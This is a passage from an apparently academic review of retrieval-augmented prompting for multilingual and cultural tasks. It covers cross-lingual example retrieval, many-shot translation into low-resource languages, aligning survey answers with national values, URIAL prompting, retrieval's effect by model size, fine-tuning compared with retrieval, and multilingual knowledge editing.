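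Cahyawijaya and colleagues also question whether similarity search suits low-resource languages. An embedding model trained on little Batak text may place a Batak sentence about a late bus far from English sentences about late buses, so the retriever will return irrelevant examples.

The researchers expected that searching English examples directly with a sentence in a low-resource language such as Batak would work poorly, so they also tried a two-step search. It first finds a similar Batak sentence that has an English translation, then uses that translation to search the English examples. This did hardly better than giving no examples, because errors build up over the two searches and the translated collections were small. Direct search did better than both random examples and no examples. The English examples it found also worked about as well as similar examples in the low-resource language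 itself.

Their concern about embeddings is still reasonable. In PARC, accuracy on reviews tended to be higher for languages with more training text. In XAMPLER, replacing SBERT with Multilingual E5 raised average accuracy by 8 points when the examples could have any topic. A better multilingual retriever appears more promising than a workaround.

When a good translation system existed, Cahyawijaya and colleagues got their best results by translating the question into English and using English examples. A developer with such a system may not need cross-language examples, which are most needed for languages that lack good translation.

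### Random examples, fixed examples and better instructions

Most of these comparisons test retrieved examples against random ones or none, using small models with little training in following instructions. Qin and colleagues' survey concludes that retrieved demonstrations bring significant improvements, which fits PARC but not the chat models people were already using in 2024.

*The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on nine datasets in 56 languages. The examples were in the same language as the question, so the retriever didn't have to match across languages. The table shows how many more points the models scored with the four most similar examples than with four random ones.

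| Task | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | +6.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Paraphrases (PAWS-X) | +2.4 | −2.1 | +0.1 |
| Sentiment in African languages | +4.2 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Questions about a passage (XQuAD) | +1.3 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Questions about a passage (TyDiQA) | +0.5 | +3.0 | +1.9 |
| Translation into African languages | +2.2 | +0.7 | +1.2 |

Retrieval improved the tested version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, on all six tasks. For GPT-4, it made almost no difference outside TyDiQA and translation, and some of the small differences may be due to chance because the researchers ran GPT-4 only once.

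Instructions on how to format the answer helped GPT-4 much more. Chat models tend to add polite phrases or explanations to an answer, which lowers an automatic score even if the answer is right. When Zhang and colleagues added formatting instructions and kept the number of random examples the same, GPT-4's score rose from 73.2 to 79.3 on XQuAD and from 72.8 to 78.3 on TyDiQA. On these two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with the new instructions and no examples than with the old instructions and four examples.

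The researchers also replaced the answers in the examples with wrong ones. On XQuAD, with the better instructions, GPT-4 scored 79.8 with wrong answers and 79.3 with right ones. Wrong answers didn't lower its score, so it can't have been learning the task from the examples or copying them. The examples mainly showed it what form an answer should take, and a sentence of instruction does that in less text. Llama 2, by contrast, lost 27 points on XQuAD when the answers were wrong.

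None of these studies directly compares retrieval with a fixed set of good examples. That comparison would also be useful, since someone who can search thousands of examples can also pick eight good ones by hand. The closest evidence is XRICL's translation example, which was the same for every question in a language. In Hindi it added 4.2 points, nearly as much as the 4.5-point difference between a general retriever and the trained retriever and reranker.

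Results from larger prompts suggest that careful selection matters less as the number of examples grows. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tested prompts of 128 examples on tasks that did not involve transfer between languages. With Qwen-turbo, its selection method averaged 61.9 over nine tasks, compared with 60.1 for random examples and 59.6 for the best of several random sets. With GLM-4-flash, the method scored 57.7 and random examples 56.2.

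### Translation with hundreds of examples

Translation is the clearest case in which an example can supply knowledge, in the form of words the new sentence needs. The survey cites two studies on translating from examples, by Agrawal and colleagues and by Garcia and colleagues. According to Salim, Carlin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Many-Shot Translation*, Agrawal and colleagues found that similar examples, reranked to cover more of the sentence's words, did substantially better than random ones, especially when they came from the same kind of text. (NoMIRACL, which the survey lists alongside these, isn't a method of choosing examples.)

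Newer models can read far more examples at once. In *An Empirical Study of Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Machine Translation*, Lu, Jhajj and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash up to 1,000 translated sentences as examples and had it translate from English into ten languages that have very little text online. They compared random examples with ones that a BM25 keyword search picked because they shared English words with the sentence to be translated. The scores are again in chrF++. Oro is a Nigerian language.

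| Examples | Ten languages, retrieved | Ten languages, random | Oro, retrieved | Oro, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.7 | 34.4 | 28.6 | 23.3 |
| 50 | 40.3 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 31.6 |
| 250 | 41.2 | 40.2 | 41.8 | 39.3 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 41.7 | 43.2 | 42.9 |

Fifty retrieved sentences did as well as 250 random ones. Retrieval's advantage disappeared at 1,000 sentences mainly because the collection had only 1,012, so the retrieved and random sets were nearly the same. With a collection of a million sentences, retrieval might still help when the prompt includes 1,000 of them.

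The benefit of retrieval varied widely across languages. With 50 examples, it added 7.2 points in Oro, a Nigerian language, and 5.3 in Tamazight, a Berber language, but only 0.6 in Mauritian Creole, where Gemini already scored close to 60. This narrowed the gap between Oro and Mauritian Creole, but retrieval doesn't always help the weakest language most. Anaang, also a Nigerian language, had the lowest score and gained 1.8 points.

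Examples also helped much less when the models translated into English. This fits the idea that the examples supply vocabulary, since the models already have the English words they need.

Drawing the examples from the same source as the test helped. When Lu and colleagues retrieved Bible sentences instead, scores levelled off or fell as they added more examples, although Efik and Ibibio still benefited somewhat. For many small languages, the Bible is one of the few long texts with a translation, so a developer is more likely to have Bible sentences than examples that match the test.

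When Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, translated into Efik, retrieved examples helped slightly more than fine-tuning on the same sentences. The model scored 19.8 with neither, 27.3 after fine-tuning on all 1,012 sentences, and 28.4 with 25 retrieved examples. Combining fine-tuning with 250 examples raised the score to 30.1. Gemini scored 33.5 with just five examples, so the choice of model mattered more than either method.

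Very long prompts can make small models worse. Salim and colleagues gave two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, prompts containing up to a million tokens of material for translating to and from Javanese and Sundanese. Scores rose at first, levelled off at about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens and then fell, in some cases below the score with no examples. One model also began writing much longer outputs near its limit, a sign that it could no longer process the prompt properly.

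Gemini may have kept improving in the other study because it is a much stronger model and its examples resembled the test sentences, whereas Salim and colleagues took theirs from other collections. They didn't test retrieval, but selecting the most useful 20,000 tokens from a million would keep a small model within the range where it works best.

They also found that instructions and answers written entirely in Javanese or Sundanese often helped about as much as translated sentence pairs. Part of the gain may therefore come from seeing more of the language rather than from matching sentences with their translations. The pairs contained only about half as much Javanese or Sundanese text for the same prompt length, which favours this explanation.

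Retrieval shortens prompts, but this saves less computation than the difference in length suggests. A system that uses the same 250 examples for every sentence can process them once and reuse the result, while retrieved examples change with each sentence, so each new set has to be processed.

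## Can retrieved examples change the values a model expresses?

Examples in a prompt can move a model's survey answers closer to those of a particular country or group. The gains are modest compared with simply describing the person whose answer the model must predict, and it isn't clear that the model's advice in ordinary conversation changes too. For making replies helpful and safe, using the same few carefully written examples for every request worked better than retrieving examples.

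### Survey answers as examples

Most of this research relies on the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and morals since 1981. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2024) used 237 statements from it, each with a blank and two possible words to fill it. For example, religion could be "important" or "unimportant" to the speaker. Choenni and Shutova filled each blank with the majority answer from one country to build a store of examples for that country.

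For each test statement, their program finds the five other statements that share the most words and character sequences with it and places them before it in the prompt, with answers filled in. One test statement was that immigration increases the risk of terrorism. Its examples showed the American majority's answers, which included agreeing that immigration fills important job vacancies and disagreeing that it increases crime. Llama 3 8B had previously tended to give a different answer from the American majority on the terrorism statement, but with these examples it chose "disagree", as the majority did.

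The researchers gave the model each statement ten times and counted it as misaligned if any response differed from the majority answer. In English, Llama 3 8B was misaligned with the US on 117 of the 237 statements. Similar examples improved its agreement on 73% of these statements and reduced it on 18%. Random examples helped less.

The method also worked in other languages, each matched to one country and tested with examples in that language. The table shows the share of misaligned statements for which agreement improved.

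| Language and country | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Command R | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, US | 70% | 65% | 51% |
| German, Germany | 72% | 68% | 60% |
| Romanian, Romania | 66% | 70% | 63% |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | 65% | 72% | 59% |
| Greek, Greece | 62% | 65% | 69% |
| Turkish, Turkey | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| Bengali, Bangladesh | 53% | – | 53% |

These figures probably overstate the method's benefit. They leave out statements that the model got right all ten times, and the examples could have made some of those answers worse. Some misaligned statements would also have improved by chance on a second run. The figures also don't show whether other countries caught up with the US, because each model started with a different number of misaligned statements in each language.

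Choenni and Shutova expected the examples to evoke a country's whole "cultural profile". But random examples from the same country should do that too, so the model may mostly be inferring its answer from closely related examples. Its explanations are consistent with this, although they may not reflect how it reached its answers. For the terrorism statement, the explanation was that "the individual" seemed to have a positive view of immigration, with no mention of the US.

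### Retrieving people with similar backgrounds

A national majority is a poor guide to someone who disagrees with it. Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025), in *ValuesRAG*, therefore retrieve individual survey respondents:

1. A language model summarises each respondent's values in one paragraph and their background, such as age, religion, education and class, in another. The World Values Survey data covers about 97,000 people.
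2. Given a description of a new person, the retriever finds the 100 respondents with the most similar backgrounds, using cosine similarity between embeddings.
3. A reranker keeps the best three.
4. The prompt gives the model the new person's background, the three respondents' summaries and a question, and tells it to answer as the new person would.

The researchers tested how well the system could predict individual respondents' answers to six other surveys. They reduced each answer to one of two sides, such as agree or disagree. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy.

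| Added to the question | US | India | Europe | Africa | China | Latin America | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.3% | 61.1% | 55.7% | 39.2% | 40.2% | 42.0% | 49.7% |
| Five random examples | 65.4% | 58.0% | 52.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% | 42.2% | 51.2% |
| The person's background | 75.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 55.6% | 48.1% | 47.4% | 57.6% |
| Background and retrieved values | 77.8% | 70.0% | 60.2% | 59.5% | 53.9% | 50.3% | 62.0% |

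About two-thirds of the total improvement came from describing the person. Retrieved values added another 4.3 points, reducing errors by about 10%. The final average of 62.0% is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between two sides would be right about half the time. Always choosing the more common answer would do better than guessing, but the researchers didn't test that strategy.

Retrieval didn't close the gap between regions either. The US led Latin America by 18 points with the question alone, 28 points with the person's background and 27.5 points with retrieved values. This comparison is approximate because the surveys ask different questions. The researchers translated the Chinese survey into English, so the results are about cultures rather than languages.

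Choenni and Shutova got their best results with similar examples, but the experiment uses random examples to represent their method. It therefore doesn't show that retrieving people works better than retrieving answers to similar questions.

A summary of someone's values may be too general to predict a particular answer. In one case, the model had to predict a 63-year-old American Protestant's view of premarital sex. The retrieved summaries mentioned family, tolerance and faith, but the parts printed in the paper include no views on sex. In a separate test, Seo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini predict people's answers from summaries of their own values. It scored 68.9%, hardly better than the 67.5% it scored from their backgrounds.

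The benefit also depends on the model. Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*, retested ValuesRAG with four models on samples from the same six surveys. Compared with describing the person in the prompt, ValuesRAG added 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 8.8 for EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model. About half of EXAONE's average gain came from the Chinese survey, on which it had scored only 31%.

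Their own system retrieves five respondents, has the model answer separately from each one's point of view, and then has it judge between the answers. It also retrieves general statements about how values relate to each other. Its average accuracy was 57% to 63%, compared with 53% to 60% for ValuesRAG. With EXAONE, the whole advantage came from answering separately. When the model read all five profiles at once, its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 56.3%, the same as with ValuesRAG. With GPT-4o mini, answering separately made almost no difference.

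### Examples of helpful and safe replies

Examples can also show a model how to treat the user. A model trained only on raw text may respond to a question by repeating it or adding more questions. Developers usually correct this with fine-tuning and RLHF. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested whether examples in the prompt could correct it instead.

They compared plain examples, examples retrieved from about 800,000 requests and replies, and a fixed prompt called URIAL, which has general instructions and three carefully written examples. In one of those three, a user asks how to torture a friend who stole money, and the reply comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests better ways to respond.

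The table shows scores out of 5 for Llama 2 7B. OpenAI models graded the replies to 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. The average covers six qualities, including clarity and factual accuracy.

| Prompt or model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.98 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
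| URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Meta's chat version, with RLHF | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

Safety accounts for more than half of URIAL's lead over retrieved examples, but the comparison isn't a fair test of retrieval. URIAL's prompt always included a safe reply to a harmful request and an instruction to be harmless. The retrieved prompts had no such instruction, and their examples came from general collections. Retrieving from carefully written safe replies might have worked much better.

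Such a store would still need a good retriever. Similarity search tends to match subject rather than intent, so a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog could retrieve a helpful answer about poisoning rats.

URIAL did less well in later tests. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested it on MT-Bench, in which a model answers English requests, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. With URIAL, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.13, against 8.00 for Meta's fine-tuned version. The untuned version of GPT-4 averaged 6.50 with URIAL, while the released GPT-4 scored 8.99.

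Much of the weakness was in the follow-ups, where untuned GPT-4's score fell from 7.96 to 5.04. URIAL's examples have no follow-ups. With one added to each example, Llama's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

Adding more random examples from a high-quality collection stopped helping after 10 to 30. Choosing one example well helped about as much as adding dozens. The researchers tried 100 candidates and added the one that most improved the benchmark score, which raised Llama's result on first requests from 6.95 to 7.61. They used the same example for every request, so this result is not evidence for retrieving different examples each time.

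The researchers also compared prompting with examples to fine-tuning on the same number of requests and replies. With up to about 50 examples, the two methods did about equally well on first requests for one model, Mistral 7B. Fine-tuning did better on follow-up requests and kept improving with more data.

The examples seem to work largely by showing the style of a good reply. Llama scored 6.83 when the prompt included URIAL's replies without the requests, almost the same as the 6.95 it scored with both. This suggests a model can pick up a polite, orderly manner without adopting particular values.

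Zhao and colleagues didn't test safety, and Lin and colleagues didn't test retrieved safety examples across languages. Choenni and Shutova worked in many languages, but they studied opinions rather than harmful requests. Their results don't show whether retrieving a safe English reply for a harmful request in Thai would make a model respond safely in Thai.

### What agreement with a survey can hide

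Matching a country's majority can erase disagreement within it. Suppose 55% of people agree with a statement. Under Choenni and Shutova's scoring, a model is fully aligned only if it agrees every time. A model that agrees in 55% of its answers reflects the population better but counts as misaligned. Choenni and Shutova acknowledge this problem and suggest that models could be less certain where people are divided.

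In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed questionnaires about their values and answered questions about concrete situations. Differences between demographic groups within a culture approached or exceeded those between cultures. Language models playing members of these cultures varied less than real people did. The models' answers also tended to be closer to what people thought their community believed than to what those people believed themselves.

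A close match on average can also hide patterns that no human population shows. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared such correlations as well as the answers themselves. In one setup, Mistral 7B's average answers were about as close to those of Americans as the averages of some Western countries are to each other. But its correlations differed from Americans' by 1.62 on Libovický's measure, while the differences between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95.

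The result also depended heavily on how Libovický collected the answers. When Mistral reasoned before answering, its average squared difference from American answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.022 if its answers were sampled at random over many runs and 0.188 if it always chose the likeliest next word. For comparison, the difference between Germany and Iran was 0.069. A researcher could therefore make Mistral's answers look close to American answers or far from them without changing its weights or the questions.

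Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, measure variation within a group to check whether a model reflects the group's real diversity or makes its members sound alike.

### From survey answers to conversation

Retrieved examples may change a model's survey answers without changing its advice. ValuesRAG prompts the model to answer as someone else, so a high score shows that it can predict that person's opinion. The model could predict that a man disapproves of premarital sex and still give his daughter the same advice about her boyfriend as it would without the retrieved examples.

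The values models express are also inconsistent between short and long answers. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, gave five small models everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should reveal her health condition. They inferred each model's values first from its choice between two actions, then from the order of its arguments in a longer response. The two sets of values correlated only weakly. The different methods of inferring values may explain part of the mismatch, but the values inferred from long answers also correlated weakly with each other when the number of arguments changed.

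People's survey answers are a poor guide to their judgements in particular situations too. Yao and colleagues found that participants' questionnaires ranked pairs of values in the same order as their answers on concrete situations about 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. A language model sorted the values from the situations into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes could have lowered this figure. But participants' priorities also changed with the subject, with conformity ranked above independence on questions of law and rights and well below it on personal life choices.

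The wording of a survey question can also mislead. In pilot work for *LKValues* (2026), many Sri Lankans rated "political freedom" as not very important when asked about it by name, but supported it more strongly when the question described a situation. The researchers think the term was unfamiliar. A system that retrieved the answers to the direct question would give the model inaccurate information about these people's values.

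The best reply is that these problems come from the examples rather than from retrieval itself. Retrieving examples from individuals, as ValuesRAG does, allows two people from the same country to get different answers. The examples could also be judgements about real situations instead of survey answers. Yao and colleagues collected ranked values and written responses for more than 6,000 questions about such situations. People's priorities were most alike when they shared a culture and were answering questions on the same topic, so examples matched on both might transfer to new questions, a possibility the researchers suggest.

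Replies that users preferred would be a less suitable source, though developers already collect many of them. In one set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, 11% of users' explanations for preferring a reply mentioned its values, while 56% mentioned its helpfulness.

Surveys may also understate the effect of examples. According to *GYROval* (2026), Kabir and colleagues found that cultural alignment effects became stronger when models no longer had to choose from fixed options. Other researchers disagree about how such options affect a model's answers, and these findings don't concern retrieved examples in particular.

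A direct test would put retrieved examples into ordinary conversations and ask local people to judge the advice without knowing which replies had used the examples. The Google researchers did this for stories written with retrieved cultural facts and found no measurable improvement. Choenni and Shutova say that researchers should study more realistic conversations before anyone uses their method in practice.

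## Does a larger or further trained model still need retrieval?

Larger models gain less from retrieval than small ones, and a poor passage can make them answer incorrectly when they would otherwise have been right. They still need retrieval for little-known facts and for anything that happened after their training. Training a model on more cultural facts also helps, though apparently less than retrieval does. Current assistants decide when to search, and some do this worse in other languages than in English.

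### Why a passage can lower a score

Retrieval helps most when the subject is obscure. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) turned Wikidata entries into about 14,000 English questions, such as who directed a particular film, and used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. On the 4,000 least-viewed subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters answered 16% correctly, and GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, answered 19%. A model with only 2.7 billion parameters did better than GPT-3 on these questions when it was given a retrieved paragraph.

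On well-known subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without the paragraph. The table shows its results on all the questions.

| | Right with a paragraph | Wrong with a paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Right without one | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong without one | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and turned another 10% from right to wrong, for a gain of 7 points. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval corrected GPT-3, but in only 14% of those where it introduced an error.

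Let A0 be a model's accuracy without retrieval, f the share of its wrong answers that retrieval fixes, and b the share of its right answers that retrieval breaks. Then

gain = f × (1 − A0) − b × A0

Retrieval fixed 17 of GPT-3's 66 wrong answers (f = 26%) and broke 10 of its 34 right ones (b = 29%). At those rates, retrieval helps only models that answer fewer than f/(f + b), or 47%, of the questions correctly without it. A model above this limit would lose points with the same retriever, even if it read passages just as well as GPT-3. A retriever that fixed 60% of wrong answers and broke 5% of right ones would raise the limit to 92%.

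Mallen and colleagues therefore propose searching only when a subject's page views fall below a threshold. For each kind of question, such as those about film directors or authors, they chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on a separate set of questions. With this rule, GPT-3 reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points better than any system that always or never searched. The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by up to half. Small models still had to search for almost every question.

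The rule would need changes for a multilingual system. A model may be able to state a fact in English but not in Amharic, so a system with a threshold set on English questions would skip some searches that Amharic speakers need. Page views also don't show whether a fact has changed. The post of British foreign secretary is well known, but a model may name someone who has since left it.

### Larger models and questions about pictures

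Two benchmarks compare models of many sizes on questions about pictures. *M4-RAG* (Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues, 2025) combines two existing collections into a test of more than 80,000 questions, covering 42 languages and 189 countries. CVQA has questions on ten subjects, including sport, traditions and pop culture, and WorldCuisines is about food. One picture shows a plate of yellow rice, which the model has to identify as chitranna, a lemon rice from India.

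The retriever used the picture and the question together to find five Wikipedia passages. The model then chose from four options. The table shows accuracy for some of the eleven models, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Model | CVQA, no retrieval | CVQA, retrieval | Food, no retrieval | Food, retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2% | 65.0% | 48.3% | 52.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.4% | 70.0% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
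| Gemma 3 27B | 74.3% | 72.6% | 66.2% | 63.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 56.3% | 63.6% | 46.2% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 68.8% | 71.7% | 60.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 73.5% | 72.0% | 65.1% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 58.5% | 62.0% | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 72.3% | 74.4% | 65.5% | 65.7% |

Gains from retrieval generally shrink as models grow, and the largest Gemma and Qwen2.5 models do worse with it. But Qwen3-VL 4B lost accuracy on food, contrary to Anugraha and colleagues' claim that retrieval consistently benefits smaller models, and Qwen2.5-VL 32B gained about 3 points on both sets. When the retriever worked from a written caption instead of the picture, every model did worse than with no retrieval.

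Anugraha and colleagues had another model rate the retrieved passages from 1 to 5 to find out why large models gained less. When the rating was below 2, models kept only 40–60% of the answers they had got right without retrieval. With the best passages, they kept 95–100% of their right answers and corrected 80–90% of their wrong ones. Larger models tended to keep more of their right answers but correct fewer of their wrong ones. The researchers conclude that large models rely more on their stored knowledge and are less likely to change an answer.

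This comparison has a weakness, because each model was correcting its own mistakes. The questions that a 72-billion-parameter model gets wrong are probably harder than those a 3-billion-parameter model gets wrong, and some may be hard even with a good passage.

Another part of the experiment suggests that large models can use good evidence well. Giving each model a human-written description of the dish removed 36% of the errors of Gemma 3 27B, compared with 17% for the 4B version. For Qwen2.5-VL, it removed 42% at 72B and 21% at 3B. The difficulty for large models may therefore be with passages that are only partly relevant, which real searches often return.

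Larger models didn't overcome the language problem either. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated the food descriptions from English, and annotators checked the results.

| Model | No description | English description | Translated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.2% | 78.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 46.2% | 57.3% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 60.0% | 74.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 65.1% | 79.7% | 74.6% |
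| Pangea 7B | 47.1% | 61.8% | 47.3% |

For Pangea, a model trained specifically for many languages and cultures, a translated description was hardly better than none. The losses from translation were largest in low-resource languages, reaching 32.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL 32B on CVQA. Translating the instructions instead of the evidence usually lowered scores less. On CVQA, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL 32B's score by an average of 3.4 points and Gemma 3 27B's by half a point. Small models often switched to English when the rest of the prompt was in another language, which may have limited their losses.

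The second benchmark has a similar pattern across model sizes. *RAVENEA* (Li, Yuan et al., 2025) tested 17 models on pictures from eight countries, with passages from English Wikipedia. Passages from a retriever trained on people's judgements of which articles were relevant to each picture raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 73.3%. Qwen3-VL gained 31.6 points at 2B parameters, 3.8 at 8B and 2.9 at 32B. GPT-4.1 fell from 86.6% to 86.1%, but the scores are consistent with a test of 209 questions, in which case the drop would be one question.

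The 31.6-point gain probably overstates how much knowledge the passages supplied. Qwen3-VL 2B scored only 37.8% without retrieval, and its score rose to 60.3% even with a retriever whose first passage was relevant only 40% of the time. Any text in the prompt may have helped this model answer in the right form. The models as a group showed no such benefit, since their average score was slightly lower with this retriever than without retrieval.

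Giving the models more text seldom helped. The first 256 tokens of the best article usually worked as well as the whole article or the best three articles. Most models remained weakest on Nigeria and Indonesia even with retrieval.

### Training the facts into the weights

A developer with a collection of documents can train the model on them instead of searching them. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) treats this choice as a question of "knowledge injection", or how best to teach a trained model the contents of a body of text. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that such comparisons have mostly used questions that need a single fact, and that retrieval has often matched or beaten fine-tuning.

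Yang and colleagues tested questions that require combining several facts. They collected Wikipedia text about events in the United States in 2024, which happened after the training data for their three small models ended. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote multiple-choice questions from every passage. The researchers compared retrieval with two kinds of fine-tuning, one on the articles and one on questions and answers. The fine-tuned models had no text to consult during the test.

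| Model | Neither | Retrieval | Trained on articles | Trained on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Training on the articles hardly helped, as scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the setup may have been unfavourable. The researchers froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones. They also cut training texts off at 300 tokens, although they had divided the articles into chunks of 1,000. If the limit applied to these chunks, most of the text was left out of training.

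Training on questions gave the best scores, but these probably overstate the benefit of fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 generated the training questions and GPT-4 the test questions, but both sets came from the same passages, so a training question could contain the fact that a test question needed. The models may also have learned to recognise the style of right answers. The same kind of training raised Mistral's accuracy by about 45 points on a separate set of school science questions. Those questions didn't depend on recent events, so the method can produce large gains without teaching a model any news.

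A developer who chose this method would also have to write new questions and retrain the model whenever the facts changed. Yang and colleagues didn't try combining the two, but Lu and colleagues did for translation into Efik, and the combination worked better than either alone. The test of 2024 events was only in English, so it doesn't show whether a model can use a fact in other languages after learning it by fine-tuning in one.

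Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, trained a model on cultural facts in 39 languages. They used Wikidata to pick people, places, foods and other things connected with 42 countries, collected pictures of them, and turned each fact into a question and answer with templates. A picture of a person might come with the question "Where was this person born?" Language models then made the wording more natural and removed questions that didn't fit their pictures.

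This produced about 22 million questions. The team trained Pangea 7B on 18 million open and multiple-choice questions, mixed with ordinary training examples so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities. Training the resulting model, CulturalPangea, took 720 hours of processing time on H100 chips.

CulturalPangea scored an average of 5.0 points higher than Pangea across seven benchmarks. Most of the gain came from recognising named people and things, which improved by 15.1 points, and from writing captions, which improved by 7.2. Scores on the three tests of cultural understanding rose by 1.6 to 3.6 points. The model also improved on languages absent from the new training data, so training can have benefits beyond the facts it covers.

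On CVQA, retrieval raised Pangea's accuracy from 49.0% to 61.9% in Anugraha and colleagues' experiment, while the further training that produced CulturalPangea raised it from 56.9% to 59.1%. The comparison favours retrieval, but the size of its advantage is uncertain because the setups differed, as the starting scores show. Retrieval may have made up for a prompt that suited Pangea badly. Anugraha and colleagues also built their corpus partly by searching Wikipedia for the correct answers, which made it likely that the right article was there. Neither team tested CulturalPangea with retrieved passages, so these results don't show how much retrieval still adds after cultural training.

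### Training that makes answers less local

Training that aims to make a model answer equally well in every language can weaken answers that should differ. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks for the emergency number without naming a country. The answer should depend on where the person lives, but a model that treats all languages like English may reply "911" to everyone.

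They tested four methods on Gemma 12B in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

- MIST trains the model on the same instructions and replies in several languages;
- MidAlign also trains it to represent a sentence and its translation by similar numbers in its middle layers;
- CLO trains it to prefer replies in the language of the question;
- English steering leaves the weights alone and shifts the model's internal numbers towards those it produces for English text.

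They measured shared knowledge with the Global MMLU exam questions and local knowledge with BLEnD questions about everyday life. The BLEnD questions had the country's name removed, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

All four methods improved the average exam score, by 2.3 points for MidAlign, 1.9 for CLO, 0.9 for MIST and 0.3 for English steering. All four also lowered accuracy on the local questions. CLO lowered it the most, by 3.4 points, which was more than it gained on the exam.

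Han and colleagues call this loss "cultural erasure", but the facts may still be in the weights. In the test, a model chose the local answer less often when the country wasn't named, which could happen even if it still knew the answer. The researchers also recovered part of the loss by adjusting the model's middle layers for shared knowledge and its deeper layers for local knowledge, which would be hard to do if training had erased the facts. A wrong emergency number is equally harmful to the user in either case.

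Retrieval avoids this particular risk because it doesn't change the weights, though it too depends on some indication of the user's country.

Qin and colleagues' survey cites five works for retrieving cultural or professional knowledge. The last, *Language Representation Projection* (Xu and colleagues, 2023), adjusts a model's internal numbers and doesn't retrieve anything. It converts the model's internal representation of non-English text into an English-like one, then converts it back in a later step. The aim is to let the model use facts it learned in English when it works in other languages.

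### Correcting one fact at a time

Retrieval can also correct single facts in a model that otherwise relies on its stored knowledge. When David Cameron became British foreign secretary in November 2023, existing models still named James Cleverly. Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact like this without retraining the whole model. Some methods find and alter the weights that seem to store the fact.

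Wang, Haddow and Birch (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing*, leave the weights alone and keep the corrections in a separate collection. Their system, ReMaKE, works as follows:

1. The developer stores each correction as a question and its new answer, in any one language.
2. When a user asks something, a small multilingual model compares the question with every stored correction.
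3. If one matches, the program puts it above the user's question. If none does, the prompt stays as it was.

They tested it with false "corrections", such as the claim that the illustrator Henning Löhlein was born in Munich rather than Bonn. Llama 2 7B couldn't have given these answers from its stored knowledge, so an answer that matched the correction showed that the model had used it. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer when the correction was in English.

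| Method | English | German | Russian | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the weights (ROME) | 68.9% | 16.0% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| ReMaKE, correction only | 96.4% | 64.9% | 27.7% | 25.4% | 5.9% |
| ReMaKE with bilingual examples | 100% | 81.7% | 62.6% | 54.8% | 32.4% |

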